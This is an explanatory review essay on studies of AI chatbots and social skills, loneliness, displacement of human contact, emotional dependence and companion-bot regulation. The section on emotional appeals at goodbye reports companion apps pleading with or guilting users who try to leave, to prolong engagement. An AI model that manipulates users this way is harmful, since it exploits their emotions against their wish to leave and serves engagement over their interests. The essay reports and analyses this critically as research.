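A chatbot can also make people better at talking to each other. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, by Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of Noora, the conversation-practice program that Axios described. One group practised with Noora for four weeks while another stayed on a waiting list. Before and after the four weeks, participants had a video call with a researcher, who made remarks that invited an empathetic reply.

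PsyPost reports that the share of appropriate empathetic replies rose from about 17% to 51% in the Noora group and barely changed in the waiting-list group. Stanford University (2025) instead gives an average increase of 38%, but also reports almost no change in the waiting-list group. Independent raters scored the calls, so the result does not depend on how participants rated themselves. The calls were also a withdrawal test, because participants had to reply without the program.

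The trial shows that practising with Noora is better than not practising, but it did not compare Noora with a human partner. It also tested a narrow skill soon after the training. Someone who has learned to respond kindly to a sad remark may still find it hard to join a group at lunch, and the skill may fade.

There is some evidence from other groups. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, describes one in which children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) read interactively with a chatbot. The review reports that the children controlled their emotions better and cooperated more with their parents, and that the chatbot worked as well as professional social workers.

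Noora's users had to come up with empathetic replies themselves, while the people who sent Claude's romantic messages had Claude write them. If social skills develop the way skill in fractions or programming does, this difference could explain why people would learn from the first use but not the second. It also suggests that the success of a practice program is weak evidence about chatbots that people use for advice or company.

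### Young adults in AI romances

Some people use a chatbot for much longer than any of these experiments lasted. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Most also shared chat records. Nine of the relationships had lasted at least six months.

Participants said they had learned new social skills, become better at communicating and worked out what they wanted from a partner. Some felt confident enough to wait for someone who would treat them well. But participants also said they had become less interested in romance with people, and Chen and Hiniker judged that some had developed unrealistic expectations of a human partner.

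These changes can occur in the same person. A young man might learn to talk about his feelings with an AI companion and then see little reason to do so with anyone else. A test of conversation skills would detect his improvement but not his reduced willingness to talk to people. This loss of interest resembles Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that flattery made conversations with friends and relatives seem like more effort.

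The interviews cannot show that AI companions caused either change. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants through online communities about AI companions and by contacting people who had spoken publicly about their relationships, so people with strong experiences may be over-represented. Many had turned to AI because they lacked support from other people, and some may already have been losing interest in dating. Participants also judged their own skills, and such judgements can be wrong. In Rani and colleagues' news study, some people felt increasingly sure that they were learning, although the group did not improve.

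None of these studies measured anyone's social skill over months of AI use. Koegel and colleagues tested conversation after four weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues measured attitudes and satisfaction over three weeks, and they call the effects over months or years an open question. Chen and Hiniker's participants could recall a longer period, but nobody had tested their skills before the relationship began.

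A longer trial could use scored video calls like those Koegel and colleagues used. Researchers would randomly assign people either to discuss their personal problems with a chatbot for six months or more, or not to. Before and after this period, each person would talk to a stranger without help, including about something they disagreed on, and raters who did not know which group the person was in would score the conversation. The researchers could also offer participants further conversations and count how many they accepted, to detect any loss of willingness to talk.

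## Whether talking to AI replaces time with people

Even people who keep their social skills may use them less if they start talking to a chatbot. An hour with a chatbot replaces an hour of something else, such as television, sleep or seeing a friend, and it reduces human company only if it replaces time with people.

### Displacement and its rival

The social displacement hypothesis is that time and attention given to a technology replace time spent with people. It became well known through research on the home internet. In 1998 the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues reported that new users who spent more time online talked less with their families and became lonelier. They called this a paradox because people used the internet largely to communicate. When they followed up with the same people about three years later, most of the harm had faded.

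The rival view, often called the stimulation hypothesis, is that a technology adds to human contact or encourages it, as messaging apps do when they help friends arrange to meet. A companion chatbot can't help in that way because it doesn't put its user in touch with anyone. It could still free up time by finishing someone's work sooner, or help her prepare for a conversation she has been avoiding. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which participants each thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

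If the displacement hypothesis is right, people will spend less time with others when they start using a chatbot and more when they stop. The stimulation hypothesis predicts the opposite in both cases. If chatbots mostly replace television, starting or stopping will not change how much time people spend with others.

Studies need to measure loneliness separately from time spent with others because loneliness is a feeling about one's relationships. The flattering chatbot that Ibrahim and colleagues tested made people slightly less satisfied with their social lives without changing how much time they spent with others.

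### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence for displacement comes from people who used AI mainly to get things done. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, with 306 randomly assigned to stop for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked AI websites and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

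Compared with the one-day group, people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely (effect size −0.10) and met people face to face more often (0.18). In daily surveys, they also reported interacting with more people, and this difference grew over the two weeks. They did not spend significantly more time socialising on average, but the difference in socialising time also grew. They worked about as long as the one-day group. These results are evidence against the idea that AI had been freeing up time for friends, because in that case people who gave it up should have worked longer or socialised less.

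In 7.7% of the written answers, participants said they had turned to other people for things they would normally have got from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. In 18.8%, they described seeking company or conversation in general, and in 42.3% they reported little or no change in their social lives.

After people stopped using AI, loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, whatever their daily use. The people who had spent the most time on it each day did not benefit most, which is evidence against the idea that AI displaces people simply by using up time. The results fit better with a change of habit, in which people who have had an assistant for years get used to asking it instead of someone they know.

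Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks and reported their own loneliness and social contact, so their answers may partly reflect an expectation that the break would help. More of the one-day group also dropped out before the final survey (26%, compared with 14%), but Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this.

The result may not apply to people who use chatbots for company. Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone attached to a companion might well refuse. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Most of these people had used AI to replace a source of help, and in doing so had also lost the company that came with asking for it.

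Two weeks after the break ended, the people who had stopped for longer were still less lonely than the one-day group (−0.16). They also reported using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference in use. It is therefore unclear why they remained less lonely.

### Giving people a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) took the opposite approach, asking 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The first version of the paper reported some advantages for the voices, but the revised abstract reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

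People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the study, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a bad month, could have made them both talk longer and feel lonelier.

Over the whole study, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. These changes could be taken as some support for both hypotheses, but every participant had a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused either change. Participants also used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, so even if all of that had replaced time with people, they would have lost only about 37 minutes a week.

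*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a group without a chatbot. The researchers asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an app that offers a virtual friend or partner, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a score for how people feel about their social lives) or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

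After one week and after two, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale against about 1.5. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Supporters of the stimulation hypothesis might take this as a sign that chatbots make people want to see others, but it could equally mean that talking to Replika reminded people of what they lacked.

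With fewer than 80 people in each group, a simple comparison has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 or more. The fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found was less than a quarter of that. Guingrich and Graziano therefore give good evidence against a large effect from short daily chats, but they could easily have missed a small one. Most of their participants also hadn't sought out an AI companion, and talking to one for hours each evening could take much more time away from other people.

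### How a chatbot compares with a stranger

Whether talking to a chatbot makes people lonelier depends on what it replaces. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness in the short term. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), it relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an AI built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

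A longer trial found that texting a stranger worked better than texting a chatbot. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) randomly assigned 296 first-term university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they did not know, some texted Sam, a chatbot Li had designed to act like a caring friend, and the rest wrote a short journal entry.

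Only the students who texted another student reported less loneliness at the end, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a summary from Li's university, the University of British Columbia. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam. The difference between Sam and the human partners was probably not due to the amount of texting, since Gizmodo reports about eight to ten messages a day with both.

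The two findings are compatible if a chatbot improves people's mood for an hour or so without changing how lonely they feel in general. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers measure loneliness right after a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues' comparison of a chatbot with a stranger would then show that the two are equally pleasant to talk to, while Li's trial would show how each affects people over two weeks.

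Li suggests that the students benefited from having someone to support. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students were more likely to return it when their partner was a person. Another, more mundane explanation is that a fellow student, unlike Sam, can introduce a newcomer to other people or turn up at the same lecture.

The comparison may have been a little unfair to the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person first, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it did not, it would have been a worse friend. The same review cites a six-week study in which students with an AI companion designed for wellness improved in general well-being compared with students without it. Well-being is broader than loneliness, so that result does not contradict Li's.

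So a student probably loses something by texting a chatbot instead of a classmate, but probably not by texting it instead of watching an hour of YouTube. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's trial, told UBC that AI companions might be valuable to people with fewer chances to socialise, such as some older adults.

### Loneliness as a cause of chatbot use

None of these trials followed people for more than about two months. Longer studies have had to observe people who chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, and lonely people have an obvious reason to choose one, since it is available at any hour, won't reject them, and doesn't require them to know anyone.

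Chatbots can look harmful simply because lonely people are more likely to use them. If a town has 100 lonely adults and 300 who are not lonely, and 30 from each group use a companion chatbot, then half of the 60 users are lonely, compared with about a fifth of non-users (70 of 340). A survey would find that users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, even if the chatbots had no effect on loneliness.

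One-time surveys cannot avoid this problem. Diyi Yang's laboratory at Stanford surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with few social contacts who sought emotional support from the characters had lower well-being. But people with few friends and a lot of worries would probably have had lower well-being anyway.

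In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tried to find out which changed first, people's use of AI for companionship or their loneliness. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

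In surveys by Folk and Dunn, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. However, these results relied on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection.

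Dunn's explanation in the Association for Psychological Science article is that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to change in a few months. This is plausible, but the analyses were exploratory (Folk and Dunn had not committed to these tests in advance), and a result that appears on only one of two measures is more likely to be a fluke. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger because that effect appeared on both measures.

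Some other change in a person's life could also both lower their sense of connection and lead them to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn asked about several such changes, including moving house and breaking up with a partner. Breakups tended to lower people's sense of connection but did not lead to more chatbot use, so they can't explain the pattern. Folk still cautioned 404 Media against calling it a spiral, because other things may have changed in people's lives. The study also measured people's feelings rather than how many hours they spent with others, so it can't show that chatbots replaced time with people.

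### In-person time among Character.AI users

The Stanford laboratory's second study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), did measure time with people. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Once Zhang and colleagues took in-person time into account, involvement with chatbots had no significant link of its own to well-being.

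The displacement hypothesis predicts these correlations, but they would also appear if the lack of company and low well-being came before the chatbot use. Suppose a woman's two closest friends move away in the spring. She sees fewer people, feels worse, and by the summer is spending her evenings on Character.AI. A survey that autumn would record heavy chatbot use, little company and low well-being, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the chatbot in their model.

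Surveying people twice should help rule this out. But Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they could not check whether it had fallen or had always been low. They also took the other measures in this part of their analysis, chatbot involvement and well-being, from the second survey, although they adjusted for earlier levels of both.

One of their own checks gives some reason for doubt. They estimated how involved people might have been at points between the two surveys by blending the answers from both. The more weight they gave to the first survey, the weaker the link between chatbot use and later well-being became. This would happen if feeling bad led people to use chatbots at the time, but also if only recent use does harm.

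Most of the original participants did not return, largely because they had left the website where Zhang and colleagues had recruited them. Those who returned had been less heavily involved with chatbots at the start and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but people who did very well or very badly with their chatbot companions may be missing for reasons the surveys did not record.

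### Replika users on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Aalto University in Finland, used Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. It compared Replika users' posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a forum about the app. The analysis covered nearly 2,000 active users, according to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a summary from HIIT, a Helsinki research institute.

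Yuan and colleagues matched these users with similar people who posted about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and with others who posted about neither Replika nor voice assistants. They compared how much each group's language had changed, which removes the effects of anything that influenced all Reddit users alike, such as a pandemic winter. After joining the forum, Replika users wrote more about relationships than the other groups did, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

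The comparison works only if the groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. They might not have, because the people the researchers interviewed often said they had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or heartbreak. A man who installs Replika the week after his wife's death will write more sadly over the following year with or without the app. Matching him with someone whose earlier posts were similar does not correct for this, because he wrote his earlier posts before she died.

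The interviews also support both hypotheses. Some interviewees described withdrawing from other people, while others used the chatbot to rehearse conversations they then had, for example with a supervisor. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told HIIT that over time "people stop reaching out". That may be true of some interviewees, but Reddit posts don't show how often anyone saw a friend.

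### How much time is at stake

Taken at face value, the measured effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.10 means that the average person who gave up AI for two weeks was less lonely than about 54% of those who gave it up for a day, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the Character.AI study, people whose involvement with chatbots was one standard deviation higher spent 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. Chatbot involvement therefore accounted for only 2% or 3% of the variation in time spent with others. The resulting difference in well-being was about 0.02 standard deviations.

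A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. If one user in twenty gave up most of her social life and the other nineteen changed nothing, the average would barely move. The trials of Replika and Sam were much too small to find such people, who would probably have been unwilling to join Zhao and colleagues' trial.

People were also seeing less of one another before chatbots could have had much effect. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried devices that recorded short samples of their day. The number of words people spoke aloud fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019. Valeria Pfeifer, who led the analysis, suspects that typed messages replaced many of those spoken words. Many people already had less company when AI companions arrived, which may be part of the companions' appeal.

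### A trial that could separate the two directions

Chatbot use may reduce time with people, loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, or both may be true. To find out, researchers would have to change chatbot use and see whether time with people changes, and separately change loneliness and see whether chatbot use changes. Zhao and colleagues have shown how to change chatbot use, but their participants mostly wanted help with tasks.

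A trial of companionship could have three parts. In the first, some regular users of companion chatbots would give them up for two months and others for a day. In the second, lonely people who had never tried a companion chatbot would receive either one or word games. In the third, regular users would keep their chatbots, but half would also text another person every day, as in Li's trial, and half would spend the same time writing a journal, so that both groups had the same amount of time left for the chatbot. The researchers would then count how many messages each group sent to its chatbots.

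| If this is true | Users who give up their companion | Newcomers who receive a companion | Users who gain a human texting partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots displace people | See others more | See others less | No clear prediction |
| Chatbots encourage human contact | See others less | See others more | No clear prediction |
| Loneliness drives chatbot use | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Use the chatbot less |

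More than one of these could be true. If people who gave up their AI companions spent more time with other people, and people with a texting partner used their chatbots less, then loneliness and chatbot use would each be increasing the other, as Folk and Dunn suspect.

The researchers would need to record participants' time with other people every week, preferably with devices like those in Pfeifer's studies, because people may misjudge how sociable they have been. They would also need many more participants than any companion trial has had so far. Each group would need about 1,570 people to give the researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 from a single measurement, though repeated measurements would reduce this number.

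The results would be hardest to interpret for people who gave up an AI companion they were fond of. They might feel lonelier for the first few weeks because they missed it, even if it had been keeping them from their friends. This is one reason to include people new to AI companions, who have nothing to miss, and to run the trial long enough for the others to get over the loss.

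## Emotional dependence on AI companions

A person is emotionally dependent on an AI companion if they keep trying to give it up because it harms them, but go back every time. For example, a woman might repeatedly delete the app because she is losing sleep, then reinstall it. Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular person or thing, so someone who misses a companion after giving it up was attached to it, but not necessarily dependent on it. A widow who talks to a companion for ten minutes each night may grieve when the company closes it and be managing well a month later. Heavy use refers only to the hours spent. A man with a broken leg might chat for four hours a day and stop without regret once he can walk.

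Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs. People stay close to the attachment figure, feel distress when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and draw confidence from it to do other things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that users of AI companions show all four. It describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship.

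### Liking and wanting

The woman who reinstalls the app may no longer enjoy it. Wanting an experience and liking it usually rise and fall together, but addiction research has found that they can separate. According to a theory by the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, repeated drug use makes the brain respond more strongly to cues that predict the drug, without making the drug more pleasant. A gambler may likewise feel a stronger urge to visit the casino each month while enjoying it less.

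*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials that looked for this separation in a total of 3,534 UK adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

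Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's warmth by changing its activations. These are the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text, and it transforms them layer by layer. From pairs of warm and cold replies, the researchers learned another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations in a middle layer made the model write as if it wanted a relationship with the user, with humour, displays of emotion and claims of personal experience. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Written instructions can have a similar effect, but users can persuade a chatbot to ignore them. The steering vector's effect was much harder to undo when simulated users tried to change the chatbot's behaviour.

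Kirk and colleagues made five versions of a chatbot, from fully cold (−1) to fully warm (+1), and randomly assigned each participant to one. They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the rest from people growing to like the cold ones. People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

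Every Friday, participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Over the same weeks, participants felt less understood by the chatbot. After a month, those who had talked to a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. This difference did not appear after a single session.

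### The pull of moderate warmth

In these trials, engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked when the steering vector was at around half strength (+0.5) and were lower at full strength. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood and declares its affection may put people off in a similar way.

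Appeal and attachment peaked at about the same setting, so a company that adjusted its chatbot to get the best ratings could unintentionally bring it near the point of strongest attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that point.

People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month. The warm versions had no discernible effect on psychosocial health, which covered depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so any benefit or harm from warmth was probably small.

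Discussing emotional topics with an AI for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing policy (−0.06). However, the emotional-topics group was no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional-topics group missed a benefit more than it suffered direct harm, although they did not randomly assign people between the one-session and month-long trials.

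### One additional person in 23

To find people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions, Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each participant. They measured wanting by sadness at parting.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less include people who talked to the cold versions, and any change in those directions counted, however small. Wanting, measured by sadness, rose for about 68% of participants, and liking fell for about 41%. If the two were unrelated, about 28% of people would show both (0.68 × 0.41). The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting still tended to move together.

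Comparing the versions is more informative. Epidemiologists use the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

Kirk and colleagues' results imply that roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot came to want it more while liking it less, against 21% of people with a cold one. The difference is about 4.3 percentage points, or one additional person for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. When warm chatbots that had emotional conversations were compared with cold ones that discussed policy, the difference was one additional person for every 11.

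The "harm" here is a pair of trends in questionnaire answers, not an illness. The result for warmth alone is also statistically borderline because Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The result for warmth and emotional topics combined is considerably stronger.

### Does sadness at parting mean dependence?

Feeling sad that some conversations have ended is only a mild sign of dependence, since people also feel sad when a holiday or an evening class ends. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. This suggests that the general rise had little to do with addiction, though it doesn't explain why the warm versions produced more sadness.

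Attachment between people also outlasts novelty. A couple married for 20 years may find each other less exciting than they did at first, yet be far more upset at the thought of parting. Kirk and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that a maturing human relationship brings benefits, whereas their participants felt less and less understood.

That answer is somewhat persuasive, but participants' feeling of being understood fell by only about 5 points out of 100 over the month. They were also paid to talk on a fixed schedule and chose from a list of 25 topics, which might make conversations with anyone tiresome. A comparison group that had the same scheduled chats with a human stranger would have shown how much of the decline was due to the AI.

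At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. Overall, 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which is consistent with growing attachment. But on average, people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, so some people may have said goodbye out of politeness.

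The trial ended when participants lost access to the chatbot, so it could not show how long their sadness lasted. Four weeks may also be too short for dependence to develop. A proper test of withdrawal would follow people after they lost access and record how many looked for a replacement and whether they slept, worked and saw friends as usual.

Changes to a product can serve as rough, unplanned tests of how attached its users are. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that after Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder and contained more language that suggests poor mental health. The reaction was stronger than when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Some Replika users were clearly very attached, though people who post about a loss are probably the ones who feel it most.

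### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

Most companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their owners profit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. These goodbyes were simulated, although the abstract describes them as "real farewells". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

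Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained an emotional appeal, from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. These appeals included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints at something the user would miss, and descriptions of grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being and run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

The researchers then tested whether such appeals work. They had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five appeals, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

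| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 seconds |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.6 | 98 seconds |

According to the abstract, appeals increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the baseline was close to zero. Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. People who got the "one more thing" reply were mostly curious, and some of the others were angry. About three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

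This is a small case of people continuing a conversation without enjoying it more, but it is not dependence. In another experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect does not seem to depend on a bond. Nobody has tested whether hundreds of such moments build a habit.

A companion's pleading may work differently on users who are attached to it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* suggests that pleading triggers the urge to look after someone in distress, so a user who leaves is both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept people talking, but their participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

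Companies have little commercial reason to drop the most effective appeal, the "one more thing" reply to a user's goodbye. When 1,137 people read replies of different kinds, the clingy and coercive ones made them more inclined to quit the app, but the "one more thing" reply did not, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye.

### Companion roles and signs of addiction

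*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of addiction in 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about chatbots. A language model extracted 8,207 interactions between people and AI companions and sorted them by the companion's role, most often friend (36%) or romantic partner (31%). It then checked them for six signs from a standard model of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, escalating use, distress on stopping, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse.

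With romantic partners, the most common signs included use to change mood (38% of interactions) and escalating use, which Agarwal and colleagues called strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life was more common with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). This may not mean that these companions are more harmful than romantic ones, because people often look for a coach when their lives are already going badly, and they mention problems such as a failing marriage when they ask for help.

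The signs are also broad. Agarwal and colleagues describe someone who sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito, then blushed and was distracted at work. They count this as two signs of addiction, though most people with a new crush also blush and get distracted. The model's labels for these signs matched human ones 80% of the time in a sample of 40 interactions, which leaves considerable room for error. Agarwal and colleagues state that the signs are not a clinical diagnosis. Their study is most useful for showing which complaints go with which roles, since Reddit posts cannot show how common addiction is.

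### Companions as a secure base

A toddler explores a playground more boldly when a parent is sitting on the bench. Attachment theorists call the parent a secure base, and they think adults benefit from one too. If an AI companion can be a secure base, someone who can turn to it for comfort after a bad date may be more willing to go on another. Attachment to the companion would then strengthen human relationships.

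*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that AI companions can help people connect with others, and offers some evidence. In a six-week study, students who used a companion designed for wellness came to feel more connected to their university than students without one. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18% had used companions to practise social interactions. Another study found that people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported greater benefits for their interactions with other people.

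The same review calls this the most tentative of its four claims, because the studies rarely compare companions with other kinds of support. The evidence about practice is also only partly relevant, because the autistic participants who trained with Noora may have learned their skill without feeling any more secure. Less encouragingly, the teenage survey found that a third of respondents had chosen an AI over a person for an important or serious conversation.

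Kirk and colleagues' trial partly tests whether a warm chatbot can act as a secure base. If it can, people who talked to a warm chatbot should have gained in social connection compared with people who talked to a cold one, but there was no measurable gain. The same result counts against the fear that warmth quickly reduces people's connection to others. Neither conclusion extends far beyond brief daily chats among people who had mostly not sought a companion.

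A secure base also has to be dependable. An AI companion is available at three in the morning, when few friends are, but the company that runs it can suddenly change its personality or shut it down.

### Laws and age limits in late 2026

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also include protections for minors.

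Since 15 July, a national rule in China has forbidden companies from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that the United States has no comparable law for adults.

| What the rule targets | Requirement | In force by December 2026 | Starting in 2027 |
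|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaking a chatbot for a person | Tell users it is an AI | China, California, Hawaii, New York | Nine more states |
| Long sessions | Remind users to take a break | China (every two hours), California (every three hours, known minors) | |
| Appeals at goodbye | Do not obstruct users who leave, or simulate abandonment | China | Oregon and Washington (minors) |
| Romantic and family bonds | Do not offer virtual partners or relatives | China (minors) | |
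| Cues that bring users back | Turn off memory and notifications by default | | California (children) |

California's new defaults come from Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that from July 2027 companies must either establish every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York has also passed a second law, which bans 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors from 1 January.

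Some of these rules fit the evidence on dependence better than others. Participants in the experiments knew they were talking to an AI and became attached anyway, so disclosure probably reduces deception more than dependence. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked for ten minutes at most, so they would never have seen a reminder that appears after two hours. Giving the chatbot a memory made little difference in those trials, which is a reason to doubt that switching memory off will help much, though the trials included only adults. China's rule on leaving addresses a tactic that has been shown to work, but its effect will depend on whether regulators treat an ordinary "goodbye" as a request to exit.

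Companies also set limits by age. Just Security reports that OpenAI may move users it identifies as probably under 18 to a version of ChatGPT with safeguards against romantic and sexual role-play. Maoxiang, a Chinese companion app owned by ByteDance, has a mode for minors with only four characters, all of them tutors or homework helpers. But according to its privacy policy, users or their guardians have to turn that mode on themselves. Children can also get around China's identity checks by registering with an adult's details.

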